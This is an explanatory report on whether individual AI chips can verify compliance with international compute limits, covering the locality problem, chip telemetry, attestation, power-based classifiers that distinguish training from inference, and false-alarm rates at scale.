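# What a single AI chip can observe about the training run it belongs to

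## What does one chip do in a training run, and why is that a problem for automatic rules?

Companies build large AI models through training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting the billions of numbers that make up a model, until its outputs improve. These chips are expensive and few firms can make them, so several proposed international agreements would regulate AI through the chips. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training above a fixed amount of computation and require official approval for runs somewhat below it.

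Someone or something has to check such a limit. At present the developer mostly does this, because the compute rules written by the European Union and the United States rely on self-reported figures, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Rival governments are unlikely to accept each other's word. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) proposes chips that would test each computation against agreed rules, and suggests this could make chip registries and even human inspections unnecessary. Whether this can work depends first on what a single chip does in a training run, assuming it reports everything correctly.

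### The chip and the training step

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. A common example, the NVIDIA H100, has arithmetic units, 80 gigabytes of fast memory beside them, and links to other chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) uses round figures for how fast data moves: 3,000 gigabytes a second between an H100 and its memory, and 900 gigabytes a second over its links to neighbouring chips. A slower network joins these groups of linked chips into a cluster. The usual unit of work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or addition. An H100 can do about 10^15 of them a second at the 16-bit precision common in training.

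A language model is a stack of layers, each made up mainly of matrices of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training feeds it text in batches of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an online guide to training from the company Hugging Face, divides each training step into three parts. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch through the layers to produce predictions. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers from the error in those predictions and computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the error. The optimiser then uses the gradients to update the weights, and the next batch begins. DeepSeek trained one model on 14 trillion tokens in batches of about 60 million, which works out to about 230,000 steps.

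Nearly all of this is matrix multiplication. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of an online book from Google, simplifies a layer to two matrices, one that expands each token's D numbers to F numbers and one that shrinks them back. For a batch of B tokens each multiplication costs 2 × B × D × F FLOP. The forward pass needs two of them. The backward pass needs four, because for each matrix the chip must compute both the gradient of the weights and the error signal for the layer before. That makes 12 × B × D × F in all, for a layer with 2 × D × F weights, or 6 FLOP per weight per token. Hence the standard estimate of a run's size:

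training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Training a large model takes more memory than one chip has, so the work would have to be split across many chips even if one were fast enough. A typical set-up with the widely used Adam optimiser, which keeps two running averages for every weight, takes 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for the averages. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on one H100. A model with 405 billion parameters needs 6,480 gigabytes, the full memory of 81 H100s. These figures leave out the activations, which are intermediate results kept for the backward pass.

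### Three ways to split the work

Engineers can split the batch across chips, which is called data parallelism. Every chip holds a copy of the whole model and processes its own share of the tokens. The chips don't need to communicate during the forward pass. Once they have computed their gradients, they average them over the links so that every copy receives the same update. A fully sharded variant saves memory by having each chip store only a fraction of the weights and fetch the rest from the others just before it needs them.

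Another method, tensor parallelism, splits each layer across several chips. Each chip holds a slice of every matrix, computes with that slice, and exchanges activations with the chips holding the other slices before and after each block. The chips cannot proceed until these exchanges finish, so this method needs fast links between them.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or each small group of chips, a few consecutive layers. Activations move forward from one group to the next, and error signals move backward. Traffic is light and passes only between neighboring groups.

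Large runs combine these methods. The operator splits one copy of the model into slices and stages across a group of chips, then duplicates the group as often as the supply of chips allows. Each chip holds one weight shard, its part of the model's parameters. It multiplies matrices of fixed shapes, sends out some results and receives others. Meta used 16,000 H100s for its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a related type of chip, for its V3 model.

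### The locality problem

A chip's local record is everything the chip can log about itself: instructions, memory contents, traffic, counters, power and time. A rule that runs on that chip alone takes this record and returns "compliant" or "in breach", and it always returns the same answer for the same record. If two runs leave the same local record but only one breaks the agreement, the rule must be wrong about one of them. More computing power or a cleverer procedure would not help, because the record lacks the information needed to tell the runs apart. So a chip can determine a property of a run only if that property depends on the chip's local record alone. This limit is the locality problem. Distributed computing researchers use the same argument to prove that certain tasks are impossible, and they call the two runs indistinguishable to the chip.

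Two realistic runs, one small and one very large, could both train a model with 200 billion parameters, which needs 3,200 gigabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter. Both runs spread the model over groups of 64 chips, so each chip holds 50 gigabytes, and each group processes 250,000 tokens per step. The small run uses eight groups (512 chips), and the very large one uses 190 (12,160 chips). Both last 100 days at 10^15 FLOP/s per chip.

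In both runs, each chip does 8.64 × 10^21 FLOP, holds a shard of the same size, and performs multiplications of the same shapes in the same order. The traffic barely changes either. How To Scale Your Model shows that the time for averaging gradients depends almost entirely on how many bytes the chip contributes and how fast its links are, and hardly on how many other chips take part. But the first run totals 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP and the second 1.05 × 10^26, so an agreement with a limit of 10^26 FLOP forbids only the second.

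The records from these two runs are similar but not identical. The averaged gradients that come back over the links differ, and the software that sets up communication normally gives each chip the size of its group, so cluster size needs separate treatment. But two different runs can also leave identical records on a chip. Suppose the 512 chips finish their 100 days. In one case the operator stops there. In the other, the operator copies the weights to a different set of 12,000 chips and trains for another 100 days. The records of the first 512 chips match in every bit, because the two cases differ only in what happens later on other chips.

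Such a handover need not look odd, because a large run has to survive the loss of individual chips. Meta's 54-day run had 466 interruptions, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones. An operator who wants to hide a run has even more freedom, because where a run begins and ends depends partly on how the operator describes it. Petrie and Aarne describe an operator who presents a single large training run as several unrelated ones in sequence. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate the number of chips in a workload as a weak signal because a state that is in effect the only customer can break one big job into many innocent-looking ones.

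The argument rules out certainty, but a chip's record could still be evidence for or against a breach. The argument also allows a rule that errs in only one direction. For example, a chip that refused all training would never take part in a forbidden run, but it would also refuse every permitted one. Most importantly, a chip's local record includes whatever arrives over its links. If other chips sent trustworthy reports of their own work along with their data, each chip's record would include facts about the whole run. Counting compute across chips relies on such reports, so it is not a judgement from one chip's own activity.

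### The scale of the mismatch

One chip can do only a tiny fraction of the computation needed to reach a typical limit on total training compute. A chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s does 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in a day and about 3.2 × 10^22 in a year, so it would need more than 3,000 years to reach a limit of 10^26 FLOP, even if it never idled. Real training often reaches only about half of peak speed, which would roughly double that time.

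*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a set amount of compute: 10^24 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues, 10^25 in another, and 10^27 in the other two. The Scher draft also requires monitoring from 10^22 FLOP upwards. For its current Rubin chip, NVIDIA lists 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and 35 × 10^15 for training at 4-bit precision, where each operation is much less precise. Running at peak speed throughout, one chip would need the following times to reach these thresholds.

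| Limit (FLOP) | Chip at 10^15 FLOP/s | Rubin, 16-bit | Rubin, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 116 days | 29 days | 3.3 days |
| 10^24 | 32 years | 7.9 years | 11 months |
| 10^25 | 317 years | 79 years | 9 years |
| 10^26 | 3,170 years | 793 years | 91 years |
| 10^27 | 31,700 years | 7,930 years | 906 years |

No chip's own counter will reach 10^26 operations during its service life. Newer chips, however, can now reach the lowest limits. One Rubin chip can pass 10^22 operations within a week and, at its lowest precision, could in principle pass 10^24 within a year.

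The counter still cannot show whether a training run is over the limit. It adds up everything the chip has done, so five unrelated jobs of 3 × 10^21 FLOP each would take it past 10^22, though each job is well below that limit. Missing a run that is over the limit is a more serious mistake. In the worked example in How To Scale Your Model, 18,823 of Google's chips could train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in about 17 days. That run is six times the size at which Scher and colleagues propose to ban training, but each chip's share is 3.3 × 10^20 FLOP, a thirtieth of their lower limit for monitoring.

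### What agreements might regulate

Compute is only one of the things that negotiators might want to control. The proposals mention at least these:

- The identity and location of chips. Scher and colleagues would have governments find existing chips and track new ones from the factory.
- Whether a chip is training a model or running a finished one, which engineers call inference. Monitoring starts with this distinction in the same draft.
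- The total compute of a run, and sometimes the compute spent on further training of an existing model.
- The size of a cluster. Scher and colleagues allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set limits between 10^17 and 10^20 FLOP/s, or roughly 100 to 100,000 chips of the H100's speed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count chips at many sites as one cluster if a single entity controls them, which makes cluster size partly a question of ownership.
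- The training data and method. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, gives the examples of a text collection that contains code for cyberattacks, and of the share of training done by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.
- The capability of the resulting model, for instance its score on agreed tests, or how far it would help someone to obtain weapons of mass destruction.
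- The purpose of the model. Baker and colleagues include limits on models specialised for military use.
- Authorisation: whether the right authority has approved the run, or whether the operator holds a licence that has not expired.

Rules can also combine these. One of Shavit's examples would cap a model's test scores only if its developer had used reinforcement learning and more than a certain amount of compute to train it to write code. Purpose is perhaps the difficult case because, as Shavit observes, training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and the two differ at most in code and data.

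### Checking afterwards and stopping at the time

A rule can be used to find out what happened or to prevent it, and Shavit's scheme does the first. Chips save occasional copies of the weights in their memory, and the operator records how each model was produced. Inspectors later compare the two for a sample of chips, looking for violations in the past few months. This suits what Shavit calls a covert adversary, an operator who will break a rule only if the violation is likely to stay hidden. Baker and colleagues also separate verification from enforcement, and cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks compliance with nuclear agreements and refers apparent violations to states and the UN Security Council.

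The 2024 memo argues that penalties after the fact may not be enough if the harm is catastrophic, so it calls for hardware that blocks the forbidden computation. Petrie and Aarne develop this into a Guarantee Processor, a small auditable processor that monitors the AI chip. They note that the hardware required depends on whether it must support claims about the past or promises about the future. For claims about the past, it is enough that tampering leaves visible traces, but for promises about the future, the device must control the chip and disable it if someone tries to break in.

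The two aims also differ in how much information is available. An inspector who arrives a month later can collect records from thousands of chips, compare them and question the operator. A chip that must stop a run has only its own record up to that moment and whatever other chips have sent it. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that control over known chips does not weaken as compute limits fall, because the regime monitors each chip individually. That is plausible for the regime they describe, which has inspectors, cameras, network measurements and reruns of declared work in the same facility, but it would not follow if each chip had to detect violations on its own.

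Mistakes also do more harm in real time. The chips in a large run wait for one another at every step, so one that halts in error can interrupt all the rest. If each of the 12,160 chips in the large run above had a one in 10,000 chance per day of a false stop, the run would average more than one false stop a day. These would be in addition to ordinary faults, and Meta's run already had between eight and nine interruptions a day.

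## What can be measured in and around one chip, and which readings can be trusted?

The locality problem would exist even if a chip could log everything that happened on it, and real logs hold far less. An H100's memory traffic alone can reach roughly 260 petabytes a day, which is too much to store. A monitor therefore has to pick a few readings, summarise them, and deliver them to someone who has reason to believe them.

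### What each source reveals

Petrie and Aarne list five kinds of data a monitor could use: memory, instructions, network traffic, performance counters and power. A clock gives the time of each reading, and a device identity shows which chip it came from.

Memory is the richest source of information. A monitor that can read it could check claims about the model's architecture or save snapshots for an auditor. Instructions reach the chip as kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. A list of kernels shows what arithmetic the chip did, the order of the operations and the sizes of the matrices. The list is also compact. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate ten kernels a second at one kilobyte each, which comes to about 86 gigabytes over 100 days, not much more than one full snapshot of an H100's memory. But the list doesn't show what the training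 text contains, because the same kernels run on novels and malicious code.

Performance counters are running totals that the hardware keeps. Ansari notes that the H100 already counts FLOP, instructions and memory accesses. It also counts traffic over its two kinds of link: NVLink, which connects neighbouring chips, and PCIe, which leads to the host computer and the wider network.

| Source | What it reveals | What it leaves out | Who could falsify it |
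|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Weight shard, gradients and activations at one moment | Other shards; where the weights came from | An operator who controls the path between the memory and the reader |
| Instructions | Operations, their order and the matrix sizes | What the data mean | An operator whose software supplies the log |
| Performance counters | Total operations, memory accesses and traffic | Order, content and purpose of the work | Anyone with full control of the host computer |
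| Network traffic | Amount, timing and destination; content if readable | Work inside the chip; what the recipients do next | An operator who can reroute or alter unauthenticated data |
| Power | How hard the chip is working, and in what rhythm | Exact operation counts; the data | The operator, if software reports it; with an outside probe, only someone who changes the workload or wiring |
| Clock | When the chip worked and for how long | What it did | Whoever can set the clock |
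| Device identity | Which chip produced a reading | Location, owner and the run it belongs to | The manufacturer, or anyone who extracts the secret key |

Petrie and Aarne argue that several independent sources are safer than one, because a cheating operator would have to keep them all consistent. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) did a simple version of this in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, checking the power readings of a desktop chip against a smart plug for 49 workloads. Agreement between sources makes it more likely that the readings are true, but it gives no information about the other chips in the run.

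### How the view depends on the chip's place in the run

The model in the earlier example has 200 billion parameters spread over groups of 64 chips. If the operator arranges each group as eight pipeline stages, with eight chips sharing the layers of each stage, every chip holds an eighth of each matrix in an eighth of the layers, or about 3 billion parameters.

The chips in the first stage receive the training text as token numbers. Those in the last stage also need the tokens, because they compare the model's predictions with the correct answers. The 48 chips in the six middle stages receive only activations and error signals. A rule that scans training text for forbidden material could therefore work on at most 16 of the 64 chips.

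The intermediate values, or activations, carry information about the text. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites research that reconstructed users' text from the internal routing of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of their many sub-networks. However, turning activations back into text would probably take a decoder made for that model, which a monitor on a middle chip would not have.

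With fully sharded data parallelism, a chip can observe more of the run. Each chip processes some of the training text. It never holds the whole model at once, but a monitor that saved each layer as it arrived could assemble a complete copy. The copy would not show how many chips were training the model.

### The Guarantee Processor and the interlock

To learn more about a run, a monitor needs to see how data moves between chips. Petrie and Aarne's Guarantee Processor would observe this traffic on the device itself. It could then issue a signed certificate of compliance without the weights or training data having to leave the machine.

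Both sides can inspect a separate processor because its design can be simple and public, whereas the AI chip's design is a trade secret. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing blocks on NVIDIA's Blackwell chip, about half a percent of the total. It could then recompute random samples of the chip's results to check them. It would also need a reliable clock and a secure source of random numbers.

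Such a processor could go in several places in existing hardware. NVIDIA's chips reportedly contain 10 to 40 small control processors on the die, the piece of silicon that also holds the arithmetic units. One of them has access to the memory controllers. Memory manufacturers are trying to add processors to their products, and network cards already have them. A plug-in module that manages the server could also work, and it already has access to power readings. But the main flow of data does not pass through it, so an operator could more easily feed it false information.

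To deal with false information, Petrie and Aarne propose an interlock, a component that all data entering or leaving the chip must pass through. The monitor could then treat the AI chip as a black box. The interlock could be part of the die, a small separate chip beside it, part of the memory, or a relay in the network.

A security boundary has to handle more traffic the closer it sits to the arithmetic units. An H100 can move about 3 terabytes a second to memory, 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of this traffic would take work equal to about 11% of the chip's computing power for memory, 3% for NVLink and 0.5% for PCIe. They favour the network card for a design that has to be ready soon, because other companies can make one and fit it to existing machines. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security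 boundary.

The network card also observes the least. In NVIDIA's NVL72 rack, NVLink joins 72 chips, and the traffic between them over NVLink never reaches the cards that connect the rack to others. Seventy-two chips with the 16-bit peak speed of NVIDIA's Rubin would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 40 days. A run that reaches the lowest proposed ban threshold could therefore take place inside one rack, where an interlock in the network card would miss all the traffic between chips. The card can also read a chip's memory directly, which would help, but occasional readings would not fully record that traffic.

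### Counters read by the operator's software

The easiest way to get readings is to query software already running on the machine. Rahman and Tajdari used NVIDIA's standard management library, NVML, to collect nine signals once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. They report that this does not measurably slow the workload. Data centres can also collect readings this way for long periods. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) used four weeks of readings, taken every minute, from 52 machines with four H100s each.

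Routine telemetry is coarse. The profiler in *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) gives more detail with little overhead. Every 20 milliseconds, it measures the use of memory bandwidth and tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices. Collecting counts for each kernel adds much more overhead. *KEET* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's tool for this, Nsight Compute, cannot record every counter at once, so it runs the same kernel several times and reads different counters on each pass.

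*Wave*, a monitoring system from 2026, depends on this tool. It tests claims about model size, such as a cloud provider's claim to be running a model at least as large as the customer paid for. Wave searches for a model size that is consistent with the kernel counters but contradicts the claim. If it finds none, it accepts the claim. Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead at 1,200 to 5,300%, so a job takes 13 to 54 times as long. If training slowed by the same factor, a 100-day run would take 3.6 to 15 years.

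Spot checks would slow training much less if all chips ran them on the same steps. Measuring one training step in 10,000 this way would add at most about 0.5% to the running time. But if each of the 12,160 chips in the large run above picked its steps independently, about 70% of all steps would include at least one slow chip, and the others would have to wait for it.

Different hardware might remove most of this overhead. *ShadowScope* (2025) proposes small checks inside the chip to confirm that kernels run as they should, with an average slowdown of 4.6%. The design checks the integrity of kernels, not compliance with an agreement, but the figure suggests that the huge overhead comes largely from the tool and that detailed measurement doesn't have to be so slow.

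Readings that are easy to collect are of little use if the operator can fake them. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. Gargiulo and Kulp add that an operator could replay readings from a permitted job while running a hidden one, and no improvement to the program that interprets the readings would reveal it.

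How much this matters depends on who controls the machine. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud customer, who controls only the programs it runs, from an operator who controls the machine itself. A cloud provider can read its own chips' counters without relying on the customer. Against an operator who controls the machine, their results hold only if the hardware prevents anyone from switching off the readings, changing them, or inserting false ones. International agreements would mostly face this harder case, because the companies and governments they bind own their chips.

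### Signed readings from protected hardware

A chip can also sign statements about itself, which engineers call attestation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) examines how this works on the H100. During manufacturing, each chip receives a unique secret key in fuses that nobody can rewrite. Only a small security processor on the chip can read this key. The processor produces a report and signs it with a second key, derived from secrets built into the silicon. A verifier checks the signature against a chain of certificates that leads back to NVIDIA.

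Attestation is part of confidential computing, which protects a workload from the owner of the machine it runs on. The host's main processor encrypts the memory of a virtual machine, a self-contained software environment, so that the host's operating system cannot read or change it. NVIDIA extends this protection to the AI chip. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the main processor and the AI chip each supply a signed report, and the AI chip releases the session keys only after the verifier validates the chain.

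The chip's report covers its identity, firmware and configuration. It doesn't include the machine's location, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats location as a separate mechanism. More importantly for a compute limit, the report describes the chip's state, not the work it does afterwards, so two identical chips could send equally valid reports before one trains a forbidden model and the other runs a weather forecast.

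To get a trustworthy record of the work, someone has to load a program that collects and signs the readings, then use attestation to prove that this program was the one running. Petrie and Aarne describe two companies building such systems, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab. In EQTY Lab's version, hardware keys sign both a record of the software present at the start and a session key, which then signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can then check what ran. But the operator can run other jobs without the monitoring software, so such a record can confirm declared work without ruling out undeclared work.

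Coverage of large systems has grown, but the published evidence still falls well short of a whole training run. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne reported that NVIDIA's early version worked only within a single machine at the time. Gu and colleagues had eight H100s in their server but could use only one at a time in this mode. By August 2026, the Blackwell benchmark described a system that also encrypts NVLink traffic between chips. Covering a run on thousands of chips would require valid reports from hundreds of machines or more, plus evidence, which separate reports do not provide, that those machines and no others were working on the same model.

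Signed readings also require trust in whoever made the hardware. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), which considers attestation as a way for customers to check which model a provider is running, notes that customers must then trust the manufacturer instead of the provider. That may satisfy a customer, but a government might not trust a company based in a rival country. This is a strong reason to prefer an openly designed Guarantee Processor, but such a processor does not yet work well with NVIDIA's confidential mode, which stops other companies' devices from reading the chip's memory. A plug-in version would lose its best source of data unless NVIDIA changed the design. NVIDIA's protections also do not cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside.

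### A probe that belongs to the verifier

A verifier can avoid relying on the operator's software or the manufacturer's keys by measuring the chip from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, a relative of the H100 with more memory, and took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Using only these readings, a program could usually distinguish training from other work. To mislead the verifier, an operator would have to change how the chip carries out the job, and such changes slowed training considerably in their tests.

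The probe is independent, but it records only one quantity, while the management library reports nine. It responds to changes in the current and not to its steady level, so it could not measure total energy use. The verifier needs physical access to the machine, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that it would probably have to keep watch on site. Fitting and guarding probes on thousands of chips would take a lot of work, although inspectors might learn enough from a random sample.

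Outside measurement also works for network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes taps on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of everything that passes. Auditors can later demand the original data for any fingerprint and examine it in a secure facility. The design's main attraction for rival states is that it doesn't need a processor that both sides would have to trust. However, because the taps sit at the edge of the data centre, they don't record which chips inside it worked together.

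### Testing a chip without trusting its readings

Monfared and colleagues propose that a verifier that trusts none of the readings could give the chip a task and time the answer. In one version, the verifier sends the chip two random matrices, A and B, to multiply. The verifier can check the result C without repeating the work by choosing a random list of numbers r and comparing C × r with A × (B × r). For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the multiplication takes about 2 × 10^12 FLOP and the check about 6 × 10^8. An idle chip answers within a predictable time, and other work delays the answer. Other tests use puzzles whose steps must run in order, or measure whether data is in the chip's own fast memory or somewhere slower.

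They consider four settings, which differ in what the verifier can trust:

- **Neither the host computer nor the chip.** Ordinary attestation fails. Late answers may still show that the chip is busy, and slow memory access may show that the test data is not in the chip's own memory.
- **Only a protected environment on the host.** This environment can create the tests and keep an honest log of the answers and their timing. The chip itself remains opaque.
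- **Host and chip in confidential computing mode.** The workload stays private and the system protects some basic telemetry. It does not guarantee a full account of how the chip's resources were used, so timing tests could fill some of the gaps.
- **The host, but not the chip.** A secure host can run the tests and obtain coarse readings, as long as other work on the chip causes a measurable delay.

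In all four settings, the tests measure how busy the chip is, which is much less than a compute rule needs. A chip training a language model and one rendering a film could both respond late. Monfared and colleagues present the results as rough indicators, not proof. An operator might also pause the hidden job during a test, or pass the task to an identical idle chip nearby. Random timing makes pausing more disruptive, but more frequent tests leave the chip less time for legitimate work.

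## Can one chip's activity show that it is training a model?

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts training but allows inference, so its monitors must tell the two apart. In 2023 Shavit saw no straightforward way to decide whether an AI chip was training a neural network or doing unrelated work, such as climate modelling. This was a problem for the proposal to save copies of the weights from each chip's memory, because a chip running a climate model has no weights to save. Until someone found a reliable test, Shavit would have exempted some chips from monitoring. Monitors could then rule out forbidden training only on the chips that the operator chose to enrol.

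Later authors were only a little more hopeful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicted that a state's work would be difficult to classify from outside measurements such as power, but said it might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code and could collect correctly labelled examples. In April 2026 Ansari reported that classifiers had recognised AI training with 95% accuracy where operators cooperated, but that no published study gave a false-positive rate for detecting it from power use. Three experiments published between June and November 2026 supply much of the missing evidence, though all three need readings that the operator cannot falsify.

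### What training does that inference does not

Inference needs only the forward pass, while training adds the backward pass and the optimiser update. Because the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, Rahman and Tajdari conclude that training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as inference on the same tokens. But a monitor that reads only power can't measure how many tokens the chip has processed, and inference on three times as many tokens would use about as much energy as training. The monitor therefore also needs the timing of the chip's work.

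The optimiser update is the most distinctive part of a training step. It does only a few operations on each number, but the chip must read the weights, gradients and running averages from memory and write new values back, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle and power use dips. In the earlier example of a model with 200 billion parameters, each chip holds 50 gigabytes and a training step takes about 4.7 seconds at 10^15 FLOP/s. Reading and rewriting 50 gigabytes at 3,000 gigabytes a second takes roughly 0.03 seconds, less than 1% of the step. A sensor that takes one reading a second would usually miss the dip, while one that takes thousands could record its shape.

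In large runs, power also follows a slower rhythm, because it falls while the chips exchange gradients. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model, based on published measurements, in which computing takes up 55 to 80% of each step and power drops by about 30% during the exchange.

Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, and in decode, it generates its answer one token at a time. Memory speed limits decode, while arithmetic speed limits both prefill and the forward pass in training, so prefill and the forward pass can look very similar. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the FLOP a chip does per byte it moves to or from memory would be enough to separate training from everything else. On an H100, 101 of the 286 non-training set-ups they tried fell within the range for training, so a classifier has to use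 changes over time.

### Classifiers that learn from examples of training

Rahman and Tajdari built such a classifier from the nine telemetry signals they sampled once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as rendering, cryptocurrency mining and scientific simulation. They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 quantities for each, including averages, variability and how regularly the power rose and fell. They trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the classification, on labelled windows and tested it on windows from runs it had not seen.

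The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly, recognising 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the others as training. Five-second windows worked almost as well. The classifier also worked on chip models it had not learned from. When Rahman and Tajdari left out one chip model and then tested on it, accuracy on undisguised work was above 99% every time. This is encouraging for an agreement that would have to outlast several generations of chips, but it depended on learning from a variety of chips. Classifiers that had learned from a single consumer chip were often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips.

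The tests used at most eight chips at once, and none included a service answering many users at the same time, which is how commercial inference usually works. But the classifier used very little information. A monitor that could read the chip's memory might find the gradients and running averages directly, so Rahman and Tajdari regard their result as a lower limit on what a monitor could achieve.

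Gargiulo and Kulp used a current probe to make 930 five-second recordings of one H200. The recordings covered 25 non-AI workloads and 17 language models, with each model doing inference and three kinds of training. Their random forest was 97% accurate on models that were not in its training data. Most of the useful information was in fluctuations below 20,000 cycles a second, and the forest did nearly as well with only one reading in 256. The optimiser update made training stand out most.

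Each of their training recordings contained at least one complete update. This is easy to ensure when one chip trains a model of 4 to 21 billion parameters, but steps in large runs can take longer. In the 200-billion-parameter example, a step takes 4.7 seconds at peak speed and nearly ten at realistic speeds, so a five-second recording would often contain no update. A verifier could avoid this by recording for longer. It is less clear whether results from one H200 hold for other chips, or for chips that spend part of each step waiting for thousands of others.

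Disguise lowers detection in the hardest cases, but it also slows training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier averaged 95.2% on unfamiliar kinds of disguise, and 92.2% once they included evaders who had studied the classifier. It scored 43 to 87% on the most difficult kinds. Gargiulo and Kulp found that disguise slowed training by 28 to 69%.

### A monitor that learns only the permitted work

Both classifiers learn from examples of training, so they depend on how well those examples represent what an operator might run. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead used an approach proposed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The operator declares what the chip will do, the verifier records the chip doing it, and the monitor later flags any activity that looks different from that recording.

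Kimpson again used a current probe on an H200. The declared work was prefill and decode for a 168-million-parameter language model, plus idle time. Kimpson trained an algorithm called an isolation forest on recordings of this work, then used it to score how unusual each new five-second window was. The threshold was set so that about 5% of windows in separate recordings of declared work exceeded it. A new window started every second, and an alarm required three out of five successive windows to exceed the threshold.

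To test the monitor, Kimpson hid training episodes of 5 seconds to 4 minutes within declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 complete episodes, although an alarm was already active when 47 of them began. For the rest, the median detection delay was 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The false-alarm figure is weaker than it looks because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and generated text for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no alarms while the chip was generating text, but a test that short can't statistically rule out a rate as high as 6.3 alarms an hour. The test day also included no prefill, the stage of inference most likely to resemble training.

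The method also depends on the reference recordings being complete and honest. If a declared workload is missing from all the recordings, the monitor flags it as suspicious. When the reference contained only decode, the alarm was on for 99.97% of idle time. These false alarms are a nuisance, but the verifier will notice them.

The other failure produces no alarms. It occurred when the recordings used to set the threshold included idle time but those the algorithm learned from did not. The idle time scored so high that it pushed the threshold above the scores for training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work. Training while the verifier is recording can have a similar effect.

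A verifier therefore cannot take a lack of flags as evidence that nothing is wrong. Kimpson recommends witnessing the recordings, spreading them over several days, and regularly testing the monitor on training that it should flag, even though the method needs no examples of training to learn from. One such test would have exposed the faulty monitor, which flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. A test with ordinary training would miss some of the other faults, so Kimpson advises using test cases that resemble the declared work as closely as possible.

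An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be hidden training or a film render. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI work, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time. The monitor also flagged a run that performed every step of training but discarded every update, and so trained nothing. This kind of monitor suits an agreement that requires operators to declare everything their chips do, because any undeclared work is then a breach. Under an agreement that only restricts training, an alarm is only a reason to investigate further.

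### False alarms on 100,000 chips

An error rate of a few percent is good in a laboratory but would produce many false alarms at the scale a verifier might work. A verifier might monitor 100,000 chips, nearly all doing permitted work. If all of them were, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, with its 3.06% false-positive rate, would wrongly flag about 3,060 chips in each 30-second window, or about 367,000 flags an hour.

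How much an inspector could trust a flag depends on how common hidden training is. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, most runs were training runs, and 97% of the windows the classifier flagged were training. The proportion is much lower when training is rare. The table applies their rates to one window from each of 100,000 chips.

| Chips secretly training | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
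|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,890 | 2,754 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 3,029 | 25% |
| 100 | 99 | 3,057 | 3% |

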